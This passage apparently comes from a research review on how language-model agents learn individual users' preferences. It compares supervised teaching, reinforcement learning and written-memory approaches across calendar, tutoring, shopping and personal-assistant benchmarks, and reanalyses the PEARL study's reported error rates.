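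The choice of teacher mattered even more. When Li, Chang and Garcia used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the teacher, its examples followed the rules perfectly, but both it and the model that copied it solved almost no circuits. A teacher that asked random questions produced a model that solved 50% of the circuit problems from actions alone, compared with 92% when the teacher asked informative questions. A teacher that calculated probabilities exactly produced a better film model but a worse circuit model, which solved 64%. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

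The word task also shows a typical weakness of imitation. In about 2% of games, the model wrongly ruled out the secret word and then repeated the same guess until its attempts ran out. The teacher never makes this error, so its examples never show how to recover from it. A model that learns from its own attempts would at least encounter such errors in training.

### An earlier version with pairs of answers

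Training on histories from many users predates these studies. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) proposed the Preference Pretrained Transformer, which learns from pairs of answers in which a user preferred one to the other. Each training example contains a user's earlier pairs and a new one. The method is a form of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate model to score them. Because the earlier pairs are part of the input, the model can learn that different users prefer different answers to the same question.

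Lau and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three groups of users, four possible answers and a small network trained from scratch. The network's rewards rose over 15 rounds with a new user, even when that user's tastes mixed those of the three groups. It outperformed a method that trains one network per group and searches for the best blend of them. They didn't test a large language model, and they drew the test questions from the training set, so the experiment shows little more than that the idea can work.

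The method is closer to oracle teaching than to Bayesian teaching because its training data contain the user's actual preferences. Qiu and colleagues also tried DPO, with the ideal assistant's guess as the preferred answer and a random flight as the rejected one. Gemma reached 66% with DPO and 76% with SFT on the same guesses.

Later work is divided on whether a model can predict a person's preferences just by reading their history. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a one-layer network, simple enough to analyze mathematically, that infers a person's preferences from example pairs in its input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models given such pairs largely fail to use the information about the person in them. It proposes adjusting a set of temporary weights for each user, which means the model no longer adapts with frozen weights.

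### Where the teacher comes from

Supervised training of this kind depends on a teacher that can calculate good updates, and the ideal assistant needs its full list of possible travellers to calculate them. With eight features instead of four, the list grows from 624 travellers to 390,624. More computing power is enough to handle a longer list, but no such list exists for real people. Li, Chang and Garcia acknowledge that their teacher has the same requirement.

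Qiu and colleagues answer that the teacher only has to work in a simple setting if the model can use the skill in a more complex one. They tested this on shopping because it is hard to build an ideal assistant for it. Their shopping results are the best support for this answer, but Li, Chang and Garcia found no such transfer between their three tasks.

Reinforcement learning requires less information than the more effective kind of supervised training. To compute PEARL's reward, one must know which meeting the student chose, but doesn't need a list of the other students he might have been and how each would have chosen. Records of real users could supply the choices without such a list. Oracle teaching, the less effective kind of supervised training, also needs only the choices.

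A Bayesian teacher might be feasible for the simulated calendars, because each user's choices follow from a set of weighted principles that the designers wrote. The teacher could treat different weightings as hypotheses, make its best guess about how the user would resolve each conflict, and write a short note on the principles that currently look most likely. A model trained on those guesses and notes would be a much stronger baseline to compare with PEARL than one trained on correct answers.

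The flight and puzzle studies didn't compare their methods with training on rewards over a series of decisions either. Their series were also short, with five bookings or at most 40 guesses, so they can't show whether a model trained on good examples would keep improving over a year of conflicts.

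## The case for a written memory around an unchanged model

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both change the model that makes the decisions. Supporters of written memory think this is mostly unnecessary. They argue that a good language model can already follow a stated preference but lacks an accurate record of the preferences this user has shown. If the calendar agent's notes included "protects his experiments, skips reading groups", an ordinary model should be able to pick the right meeting without training on calendars. Notes are also easy to inspect, and the student could delete a wrong one himself.

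For this to work, an untrained model has to write good notes from its experience with the user, and then act on them.

### Twenty sessions with the same user

Mehri and colleagues built MultiSessionCollab to test such an agent as a tutor. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays 100 users who want help with problems that the agent can't see. Each user has three preferences, drawn at random from a list, about how the agent should behave. One user might want replies of at most three sentences, no pleasantries, and an example with every explanation. Each user brings the agent 20 problems from each of five collections, one problem per session: two collections of maths problems and one each of logic puzzles, general knowledge questions and medical questions. A session lasts at most ten exchanges.

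The user keeps a *draft answer*, which starts as "I don't know" and is never shown to the agent. The user revises it only when a reply is helpful and follows all three preferences. If the agent gives a correct explanation in five sentences to someone who wants three, the draft doesn't change and the user asks for a shorter reply. Real people would probably take in some of the explanation anyway, but Mehri and colleagues wanted ignoring a preference to have a clear consequence.

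They measure task success (whether the final draft is correct), user effort (how often the user has to insist on a preference), and conversation length.

After each session, the agent writes a *reflection*. It rereads the conversation along with its existing notes, works out what the user asked it to change and what satisfied them, and updates the notes. All the notes go into the agent's instructions at the start of the next session. Before each reply, a language model also picks out the relevant notes and supplies them again. After 20 sessions, the notes average 216 tokens, about a hundredth of the length of the conversations they come from.

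### Results with and without notes

These are averages over the five collections. The last column counts messages from both sides.

| Agent | Task success (%) | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no memory | 41.78 | 2.98 | 15.96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, memory | 46.38 | 1.96 | 14.53 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no memory | 42.35 | 3.00 | 15.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, memory | 45.47 | 2.65 | 14.17 |
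| Llama-3.1-8B, no memory | 34.04 | 2.63 | 15.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory | 35.51 | 2.11 | 14.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory and trained reflections | 36.75 | 1.85 | 14.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no memory | 36.21 | 2.67 | 14.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, memory | 35.18 | 2.62 | 14.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, memory and trained reflections | 39.64 | 2.01 | 14.02 |

With memory, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points, and its users had to correct it about a third less often. Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate fell by 1.03 points when it used its own notes.

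With Llama-3.3-70B, memory reduced the number of corrections and messages, and this reduction grew fastest over the first five sessions and levelled off towards the last ten. The advantage in task success also grew, but unevenly, and it was close to zero in some sessions. One would expect early gains when there are only three preferences to learn and the user complains whenever the agent violates one.

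The content of the notes also matters. Mem0, a widely used memory system, extracts information after every exchange and searches for relevant entries before each reply. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's success to only 43.27%, with 2.19 corrections per session. Mem0 tended to store facts from the problems, such as the importance of communicating with parents, while the reflections recorded that the user liked a narrative style and several possible approaches.

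Giving the agent its old conversations worked less well than giving it notes. On the medical questions, an agent given its full history often wrote incoherent replies and solved 44.05%, compared with 45.84% with no memory and 49.95% with notes. On the logic puzzles, however, an agent given its last three conversations needed fewer corrections per session than one with notes (1.68 compared with 1.89), although it solved fewer of the puzzles.

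Surprisingly, the agent with notes solved 46.4% of the problems, about the same as an agent that received the user's true preferences from the start (46.3%). Mehri and colleagues think the agent with notes did as well, despite having to learn the preferences, because its notes recorded when each preference applies and how to satisfy it. The agent with the true preferences needed fewer corrections, 1.61 per session against 1.96.

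But 1.61 corrections is a lot for an agent that has the preferences in its instructions. Either it often failed to follow them or the simulated user complained without cause. The same model solved 62.3% of the problems when the simulated users had no preferences. Adding preferences lowered that by about 20 points, and telling the agent what they were recovered fewer than five. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a proof is harder to explain in three sentences. Still, these results weaken the idea that a model lacks only a good record of the user's preferences.

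### Training the reflections

The two smaller models improved when they learned to write better reflections. SFT first trained them on reflections written by Llama-3.3-70B. In the GRPO stage, the model wrote eight reflections per conversation, and a judge model scored each from 0 to 3. The judge saw a reference reflection and the messages in which the user had insisted on a preference. It gave the highest score to reflections that covered every preference, offered usable advice and invented nothing. A further reward encouraged the right format.

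Suppose a user asks for bullet points early in session 4 and for a summary at the end. A reflection that records both requests scores higher than one that records only the bullet points. The score is final before session 5 begins, so later sessions don't affect the reward. The trained reflections still helped in later sessions. With them, Qwen-2.5-7B ended 3.43 points above its baseline without memory and 4.46 points above its result with untrained reflections.

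So a model can learn to write useful notes without multi-step reward, at least when a judge can recognise a good note as soon as the model writes it. Recognising one is easy in the tutoring task because the user's complaints state what the note should contain. PEARL's agent gets no such complaints, so a judge would need to know the hidden principles behind the biology student's choices to score a note about his priorities on the day the agent writes it.

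Mehri and colleagues don't report how the models did after SFT alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from GRPO. Training also changed these two models to some extent. The researchers had to choose their training settings carefully because the models were getting worse at writing replies, which suggests that the same trained weights produced both the reflections and the replies. The results for Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b are therefore better evidence for keeping the model unchanged.

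### Learning which notes to use

With more preferences, the agent can't pay attention to every note at once. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, keep the chat model frozen and learn which notes to show it. In their method, VARS, a small separate model turns conversations into cards with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". Cards that always apply go straight into the context window. The system scores the others for each new message:

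score = relevance to the message + z · v

v is a list of 256 numbers describing the card, and z is a list of the same length describing the user. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives the user's bonus for that card. The three cards with the highest scores go to the chat model. z combines a long-term part that the system keeps across sessions with a short-term part that starts from zero in each session.

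The feedback is crude. A program looks for words such as "redo" or "thanks" in the user's next message and turns them into a reward between −1 and 1. If the reward is above the user's running average, z moves towards the cards the agent just used, and otherwise it moves away from them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, but it adjusts only which notes are chosen and uses only the user's next message as feedback.

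Hao and colleagues tested it on a version of MultiSessionCollab with maths and coding problems, using Llama-3.1-8B as the agent. The 60 users had an average of 43 preferences each, and each user had 60 sessions.

| Agent | Task success (%) | Sessions that ran out of turns (%) | Tokens the user wrote per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3 | 29.2 | 232.9 |
| Reflections | 54.4 | 28.8 | 207.5 |
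| Cards without z | 52.0 | 44.3 | 188.4 |
| VARS | 55.2 | 26.4 | 193.6 |

VARS made conversations more efficient but hardly affected how many problems the agent solved. Its lead over reflections in task success could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The reductions in timeouts and user tokens were statistically significant (p = 0.046 and 0.021), but the tests were one-sided, which assumes that VARS can't be worse. A two-sided test would double these values, and the reduction in timeouts would no longer be significant.

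The long-term part of z also probably did little. After 60 sessions, its average length was 0.0033. If the cards' vectors have a length of about 1, which is typical, the long-term part can change a card's score by less than 0.01, enough to break a near-tie but not much else. Whatever z contributed probably came mostly from the short-term part, which adapts within a session rather than storing a memory of the user.

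### The largest gain from notes alone

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains without changing the model's weights. Its agent, based on GPT-4o, fetches and puts away objects in simulated homes and offices, or chooses between products in an online shop. The agent keeps short notes on each user and looks up the relevant ones before acting. If it finds none, it can ask the user. When it makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and the agent adds a note or rewrites an old one.

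The agent repeated the same learning tasks several times and then handled new requests from the same users, without any questions or corrections. In the household tasks, it succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the same model without memory. In the shop, the first learning phase raised its success rate only from 27.8% to 41.3%. After a second phase, in which the users' preferences had changed, the agent with memory reached 70.3%, while the one without memory stayed at 27.0%.

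General habits can't easily explain such differences. Liang and colleagues deliberately gave the household users preferences that common sense wouldn't predict, and the agent couldn't get help during the test, so it must have used its notes about each user.

Most of this came from the corrections. In the household tasks, an agent that learned only from corrections reached 67.9%, and one that could only ask questions reached 54.1%. The corrections were very informative, however. In the shop, a program identified the exact feature that made the chosen product unacceptable. When a user says that a camera has the wrong kind of viewfinder, the agent can copy that into its notes almost word for word.

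### When the user doesn't say

The main objection to the evidence so far is that the tutoring users state their preferences every time the agent violates one, while real people may only hint at theirs, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge. A survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), distinguishes *explicit* preferences, which users state, from *implicit* ones, which an agent has to infer from their behaviour or the context.

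The biology student does neither. The calendar shows that he went to the calibration check, but not why. Perhaps he puts experiments first, prefers short meetings, or would rather see a postdoc than the head of the lab. An agent can record a stated preference after hearing it once, but to infer one, it has to keep several explanations in mind and compare them with later choices. This is much closer to what the ideal assistant does in the flight task.

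Memory seems to help less when users express their preferences indirectly. In a small experiment in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models showed less awareness of preferences that users expressed through their style or their reactions to past experiences than of those they stated outright. The drop was smaller with Mem0 than with a plain search of old messages.

The best test of the objection comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*. Their four simulated users, based on television characters with the names and places changed, work with a personal assistant for 99 sessions over four months. Each user has 28 settings, such as how long replies should be at work or whether the agent may act without asking in private matters. Users react to what the agent does, for instance by objecting to a reminder they didn't ask for, but automatic checks block any message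 that names the setting. At the end, the agent has to choose the right setting in new situations. The table gives averages over four language models:

| Memory | Correct settings (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2 |
| None | 49.6 |
| Search over old messages | 49.9 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 |
| MemOS, a similar system | 50.0 |
| One file of notes, always in view | 59.2 |

A file of notes therefore helps even when users never state the preference, but the gain is 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6), far less than Liang and colleagues reported. When Li, Chen and colleagues told the models the right setting, the models chose it at least 96% of the time for every user. In this task, then, the models lack a record of the preference, as supporters of written memory maintain, and the hard part is producing that record from people's reactions.

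The three systems that search their memory failed because they look for entries that resemble the user's latest message, and an objection to last month's reminder doesn't resemble this week's request. In one case, all four kinds of memory had stored the objection, but only the file brought it into the agent's context. In a sample of test situations, a usable preference appeared in the context 54% of the time with the file and 2% with the search systems. Keeping a short set of notes permanently in context, as the tutoring agent does, avoids this problem.

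Training the note-writer can also help with implicit preferences. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write notes for a much larger, frozen agent. Each note contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. The training was supervised and used no reward from the agent's later decisions. On multiple-choice questions about users with implicit and changing preferences, the frozen agent (Qwen3.5-397B) was right 44.6% of the time without memory, 47.0% with Mem0 and 53.7% with the trained writer's notes. Notes from the same writer before training lowered accuracy to 39.3%. The agent did best, at 56.9%, when it read the whole history, so the trained writer's notes saved space but were less accurate than the full history.

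Training the writer helped less consistently when the agent had to place orders and make bookings. Qwen3.5-397B averaged 0.34 out of 1 with the untrained writer's notes and 0.33 with the trained writer's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another frozen agent, improved from 0.29 to 0.36. Even with a profile of the user's true preferences, the two agents scored only 0.33 and 0.38, so most of their failures had causes other than poor notes.

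Other work casts more doubt on whether models use what they know about a user. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns about a peanut allergy while polishing an email, stores it correctly, and later fails to account for it when recommending a Thai dish. The best systems acted suitably on at most two thirds of the preferences they remembered.

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a task where the agent learns only from its own choices. Each simulated user has a favourite tool in each of ten areas, such as an app for ordering coffee. The agent picks a tool, and the user's feedback shows only whether the choice was right. After 500 rounds, Qwen3-30B chose correctly 53.4% of the time when given a complete log of its past attempts and successes. A simple statistical learner, which estimates each tool's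 chance of success and tries uncertain ones more often, reached 80.4% without a language model making the choice.

Part of that difference comes from exploration, since a log can't reveal a favourite the agent has never tried. But even when the language model had the learner's probabilities and made the choice itself, it was right only 34.1% of the time, although the probabilities favoured the correct tool in 83% of cases. The best arrangement, at 84.3%, let the statistical learner decide by default and followed the language model only when the user's request named a tool. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, but a separate program learned about the user, and it stored numbers instead of written notes.

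## Do models without special training learn from their history?

The argument for special training assumes that an ordinary language model learns little about a user from a record of past decisions. If this assumption is wrong, or soon becomes wrong, it matters much less whether the training uses rewards or examples. Li and colleagues tested the assumption on their calendar task, showing models 20 past rounds and including five events in each conflict.

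### Eleven models on the calendars

| Model | Average error rate | Error reduction rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 0.35 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.026 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.38 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.38 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | −0.039 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.41 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | −0.029 |
| OLMo3-32B-Think | 0.45 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | −0.027 |
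| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 1.00 | −0.004 |

Random picks would be wrong 80% of the time, so most of these models choose fairly sensibly, but they do so from the start. On the first conflict of the year, with no history, GPT-5 was wrong 42% of the time and Gemini 30%. Over the whole year, GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time and Gemini 38%. The first-conflict figures come from few decisions, but the comparison shows no sign that history helps much.

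OLMo3-7B-Instruct was wrong on nearly every conflict, which is far worse than chance. It also scored 0 on ranking, where random rankings average 0.5. It almost certainly failed to answer in the required format, so these scores don't measure whether it learned preferences.

Li and colleagues conclude that current models can't adapt to a user in this way, but their results are consistent with a little adaptation. A model that never learns should have an average error reduction rate slightly below zero, because the formula weights increases in errors more heavily than decreases. Going from 8 errors to 12 counts as −0.5, while going from 12 to 8 counts as only +0.33. With about ten errors per quarter, such a model's expected rate is around −0.06. GPT-5, GPT-5-nano, Gemini and Qwen3-30B-Think all scored between 0.09 and 0.16. Any one of them could have scored above −0.06 by chance. The four results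 together are slightly stronger evidence of adaptation, but the models all faced the same conflicts, and the last quarter may have been easier.

Even Qwen3-30B-Think, which had the highest rate, didn't improve steadily. Its running averages imply error rates of roughly 38%, 30%, 40% and 32% in four successive parts of the year.

The study also varied the number of events and the size of the window, but it reports those results only for Qwen3-8B. The model made more errors as conflicts grew from two events to five. Chance explains some of that increase, since random picks would be wrong 50% of the time with two events and 80% with five. The same increase appeared in single conflicts without any history, so it mainly reflects the difficulty of weighing more events.

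Increasing the history window from one past round to 20 had little effect on the error reduction rate, and sometimes made it worse. A model that used its history well should have benefited from the extra rounds, but with only ten users, the measure is too noisy to detect a small benefit.

### What the prompts asked for

The instructions may have held the models back. Past decisions are only one of the six things they list to consider, along with factors such as the organisational hierarchy, the urgency of each event and the impact on stakeholders. The prompt calls for the event "that should be accepted", which encourages a general judgement about what matters at work. It contains no instruction to predict what this particular person would choose.

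The same problem appears in a published example where a doctor's appointment overlaps with a meeting about a technical incident. GPT-5 correctly ranked the appointment first, while Qwen3-32B ranked the meeting first because of the business risk. Li and colleagues explain that nobody else can attend a medical appointment for the user and that it is hard to move. Those reasons apply to almost everyone, so a model can get this conflict right or wrong without learning anything about the user.

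They also tried two prompting methods that they describe as agentic. One is ReAct, a common way of running an agent in which the model reasons, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and continues. In the calendar test, ReAct was only an answer format. The model wrote its reasoning in one labelled block and its decision in another, in a single response. The version with memory first had to copy out the past rounds it had just received. Neither version had actions to take before deciding, and neither kept notes for the next conflict.

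ReAct had an average error rate of 0.39 and an error reduction rate of 0.007. With memory, the rates were 0.40 and −0.162. The study doesn't report which model produced these results, so we can't tell whether the formats helped or hurt. Either way, the results are weak evidence about what prompting can achieve.

The Strategy Hub without training is a better test, because the model can at least write notes. But the study reports this setup only for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the table, and the hub helped that model only slightly. Running GPT-5 with the same hub would have required no training and would have shown whether a stronger model can keep useful notes on its own.

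### Newer models and longer histories

No later study appears to have repeated the calendar test, so nobody knows how models from late 2026 would do on it. There is reason to expect progress, because GPT-5.2 already matched a specially trained 14-billion-parameter model in the repeated games, and newer models clearly make some use of a person's history in other tests.

The best evidence comes from *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 54 models on data from 42 real people. Each person logged meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days, then answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The models had to predict the answers. On average, they got 34.8% right without any information about the person and 47.2% right with the full log.

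GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 35.0% without the log to 55.0% with the full log. It started level with the average model, so its lead comes from learning more from the log rather than from better assumptions about people in general. It reached 51.2% with only the first 14 days, and the remaining weeks added less than four points.

The models also seem to use the relevant parts of the log. When the researchers removed the entertainment events, three versions of GPT-5 lost an average of 12.8 points on questions about leisure.

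But the researchers invented about half of the events to fill gaps in the logs. In these events, a person's behaviour indirectly reflects their survey answers. Removing the invented events lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points in four models, so some of the measured gain depends on clues that the researchers added. The test also measures only how well a model reads somebody's history once, not whether an agent improves over a series of its own decisions.

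*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested seven agents that operate a simulated iPhone for one invented user. The agents received a history of 3,051 events, along with requests that left out details, such as a booking at "my usual restaurant". When the history contained a clear answer, they got 62% to 76% of the details right. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but met every requirement in only 47.7% of tasks, partly because it often guessed details that it should have asked about. The paper doesn't report results without the history, so the agents may have got some details right by choosing sensible defaults.

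Models still fall short of a good statistical learner when learning from choices. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) compared a language model that read a person's choices with a Bayesian learner on several datasets, including choices of cars and beer. The language model fell further behind on four datasets, by up to 17 percentage points. On the others, it improved about as fast but from a lower starting point.

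### Corrections, behaviour and failures

Models often fail to apply a user's stated corrections to later tasks, although these should be the easiest kind of evidence to use because the user says what should change. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that people had given to coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks. Without the corrections, the models met 31.6% of the requirements. Searching stored corrections with Mem0 raised this to 42.5%, and putting a full list of rules in the context window raised it to 55.0%.

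The table compares these results with those for other kinds of evidence. The figures are percentages of correct choices or of requirements met.

| Evidence | Study | No history | History | Preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated corrections | Zhou and colleagues | 31.6 | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| Reactions to the agent's behaviour | Li, Chen and colleagues | 49.6 | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| Daily behaviour (GPT-6 Astra) | Zhang, Huang and colleagues | 35.0 | 55.0 | 73.2 |
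| Success or failure of the agent's choices | Gan and colleagues | – | 53.4 | 34.1 |

The tasks differ too much to compare absolute scores across rows, but history adds between 10 and 20 points in the first three. The meaning of the last column also varies slightly between rows, because GPT-6 Astra received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers along with the log, and the model in the last row received estimated probabilities.

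Success and failure may be the hardest evidence to learn from, because a failure rules out only one option and can even mislead a model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. Once a failed call was in the transcript, the models wrote that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, regardless of the error message. The calendar record largely avoids this problem because it shows the student's real choices.

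### Does a larger model learn more?

Larger models usually make better decisions, but they don't always gain more from the history:

| Measure | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate on the calendars | GPT-5: 0.35 | GPT-5-nano: 0.41 |
| Error reduction rate on the calendars | GPT-5: 0.092 | GPT-5-nano: 0.122 |
| Details correctly inferred on the phone | Claude Opus 5: 76.3% | Qwen3.8-27B: 62.1% |
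| Points gained from notes on a user's reactions | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10.7 | Qwen3.8-27B: 9.8 |
| Points gained on food questions from food events | GPT-5: 8.9 | GPT-5-nano: 2.6 |

The last row is the clearest sign that size helps a model learn about a person. GPT-5-mini, between the two in size, gained 4.0 points. Larger versions within a single release also did better when Zhang, Huang and colleagues supplied the log, a profile and the summary. GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Astra scored 64.5%, 67.0% and 73.2%.

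A newer release doesn't always score higher. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 59.9%. Reasoning first doesn't always help either. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents errands such as ordering food for 56 invented users with over 2,000 preferences. When the agents could see the full history, reasoning first raised GLM-4.5's success rate from 30.7% to 36.4% but lowered Kimi-K2.6's from 37.8% to 29.3%.

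### Inferring, keeping and acting on a preference

An agent can fail to infer a preference, infer it but then forget it, or remember it but not act on it. Forgetting can't fully explain the failures on the calendar tasks, because the last 20 choices are in the model's context window.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests inference separately from memory. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, some of whose preferences changed after a life event. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never the new preference. The model chooses among five replies, one of which suits her old preference. The benchmark includes only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so ordinary assumptions about people rarely help. The best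 of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time.

They gave two newer models 200 of the questions about changed preferences:

| Correct answers (%) | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models weren't simply failing to find the evidence. They did better when the user stated the change in preference, which suggests they had failed to infer it. The inference is usually possible, since at least two of three human annotators identified the new preference in 86.7% of 60 sampled questions. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the change, so inference wasn't its only problem.

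Untrained models can infer more when a procedure makes them state their conclusions and check them. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, tested whether a model could fill in details that a user had left out of a request. Someone who chooses cheap restaurants, free attractions and compact cars probably wants an economy ticket, even if they have never booked a flight. In the researchers' method, PREFINE, a 20-billion-parameter model writes a hypothesis about the user after each session, checks it against everything the user has done so far and revises it if it doesn't fit. GPT-5 then uses the hypothesis to complete the request. These are its scores when the current conversation contained no hints:

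| How often the needed detail appears in the history | GPT-5 with the full history | GPT-5 with PREFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Several times | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| Once | 48.1 | 76.2 |
| Never | 21.2 | 39.9 |

This supports PEARL's idea of separating the inference from the decision. It also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning is necessary, because neither model had special training for the task. The test covers only five kinds of preference, such as low cost or travelling alone, and the same researchers designed the test and the method. Real priorities would probably be harder to state as a single hypothesis.

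Models can lose information when they keep preferences in notes. In *HorizonBench*, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also took notes on the relevant conversations and were told to record any changed preferences. They scored 21.5% and 42.0% when answering from these notes, worse than when they read the conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues' results on errands suggest that notes are more useful to weaker models. Notes raised o4-mini's success rate from 21.0% to 27.0% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.6% to 42.7%.

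Agents can also fail to act on a preference they already know. The coding agents often ignored rules they had been given, and some repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Giving them only the relevant rules didn't help, with compliance at 54.0%, compared with 55.0% for the full list. Compliance rose to 70.1% when Zhou and colleagues added explicit criteria to each rule and checked the agent's work against them.

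Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with their personal assistants, which almost always picked the right setting when told what the user wanted. For five difficult settings, such as keeping replies short or leaving out the reasoning, telling the assistants what the user wanted raised correct choices from 33% to 96%, but raised the share of replies that followed the setting well only from 24% to 59%. For example, one assistant chose to leave out its reasoning but still listed three reasons for its answer.

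Models can also apply a preference too widely. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of situations in which the same preference remains valid but doesn't always apply. The models applied it in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and both responses were appropriate in only 4% to 18%. Written notes can make this worse. The personal assistants chose the right setting for both work and private life in 21.8% of cases without memory, but in only 14.4% with a file of notes, because they carried preferences from one context into the other. Similarly, an agent that notes "experiments first" for the biology student could send him to a routine calibration check on the day of his qualifying exam.

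## Is the gain learning about the user or something else?

Most untrained models make about as many errors on the student's calendar in December as in January. PEARL's agent makes far fewer by December, and Li and colleagues conclude that it has learned to update its decisions as it learns about the user. Other explanations could account for the same results. The agent may have started the year with better habits, it may have met the test users or very similar people in training, or its advantage over the SFT model may come from notes and extra turns that the SFT model didn't have.

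### A better start

An agent that chose among five events at random would be wrong 80% of the time. On the first conflict of the year, before there was any history to learn from, nine of the eleven untrained models were wrong only 30% to 44% of the time. Qwen3-4B, which Li and colleagues trained to make PEARL, was wrong 44% of the time. PEARL's average error rate of 12% is 68 points below chance, and 36 of those points come from the untrained model's general knowledge of how labs and companies usually work.

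The first-decision figures are rough. All are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each is an average of 50 answers, perhaps five attempts at the first conflict of each of the ten users. Ten conflicts is a small sample, but the same nine models were wrong 35% to 45% of the time over the whole year, so the first conflicts probably weren't unusually easy.

Training can improve these general habits, and the calendars contain regular patterns that an agent can pick up. The generator creates a rival event by altering an ordinary one in a few standard ways, such as attaching a deadline, adding a senior attendee or requiring people to come in person. After enough practice, an agent could learn that an event marked "milestone due 5pm" usually beats a weekly meeting. That rule would help on the first day with any new user, even if the agent knew nothing about them.

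An experiment with household tasks suggests how much of an agent's gain can come from habits like these. *MemHarness* (2026) describes an agent that learns, through reinforcement learning, to rewrite stored experiences to fit its current situation. The agent completed 85.2% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 76.4% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning without memory. With its memory switched off during testing, it still completed 83.0%, keeping 6.6 points of the 8.8-point gain. ALFWorld has no user to learn about, and the share could differ for calendar tasks. The same test would be easy to run on PEARL's agent by removing its record and notes, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

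To estimate how much of PEARL's lead was there from the start, suppose again that an agent's error rate changes by the same amount from each quarter to the next. Its average error rate A is then halfway between the rates in the first and last quarters:

A = (E₁ + E₄) / 2

By the definition of the error reduction rate R, E₄ = (1 − R) × E₁. Putting this into the first equation and solving for E₁ gives:

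E₁ = 2A / (2 − R)

For PEARL, A is 0.12 and R is 0.761, so E₁ = 0.24 / 1.239 = 0.194 and E₄ = 0.239 × 0.194 = 0.046. The same calculation for all four versions gives these estimates, which are not published results:

| Version | First quarter | Last quarter | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.44 | 0.46 | −1 |
| Zero-shot with the hub | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2 |
| SFT | 0.32 | 0.22 | 10 |
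| PEARL | 0.19 | 0.05 | 15 |

The calculation treats the ten users as if they all had the same error rates, which adds some inaccuracy.

Before rounding, PEARL's error rate falls by about 4 points more than the SFT model's. With ten users and 26 decisions per quarter, that difference has a standard error of about 5 points if errors are independent, so it could easily be chance. The two agents' average error rates differ by 15 points, and 13 of those points are already present in the first quarter. On this estimate, PEARL's agent is mainly better from the beginning, and we can't be confident that it learns more during the year. However, the conflicts that an agent still gets wrong at a 19% error rate are probably the hard ones, so a 15-point fall from 19% may take more learning than the same fall from 32%.

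The picture changes completely if the agent learns quickly at first. Suppose PEARL's agent begins the year at 44%, no better than the untrained model, and its error rate falls towards a floor of 6%, with the distance to the floor halving every 11 rounds. After t rounds, its error rate is:

e(t) = 0.06 + 0.38 × 2^(−t/11)

This curve gives error rates of about 25% in the first quarter and 6% in the last. Its average error rate is 12% and its error reduction rate is 0.76, which both match the published values. In this case, the agent starts with no advantage and gains most of its eventual advantage within about three months.

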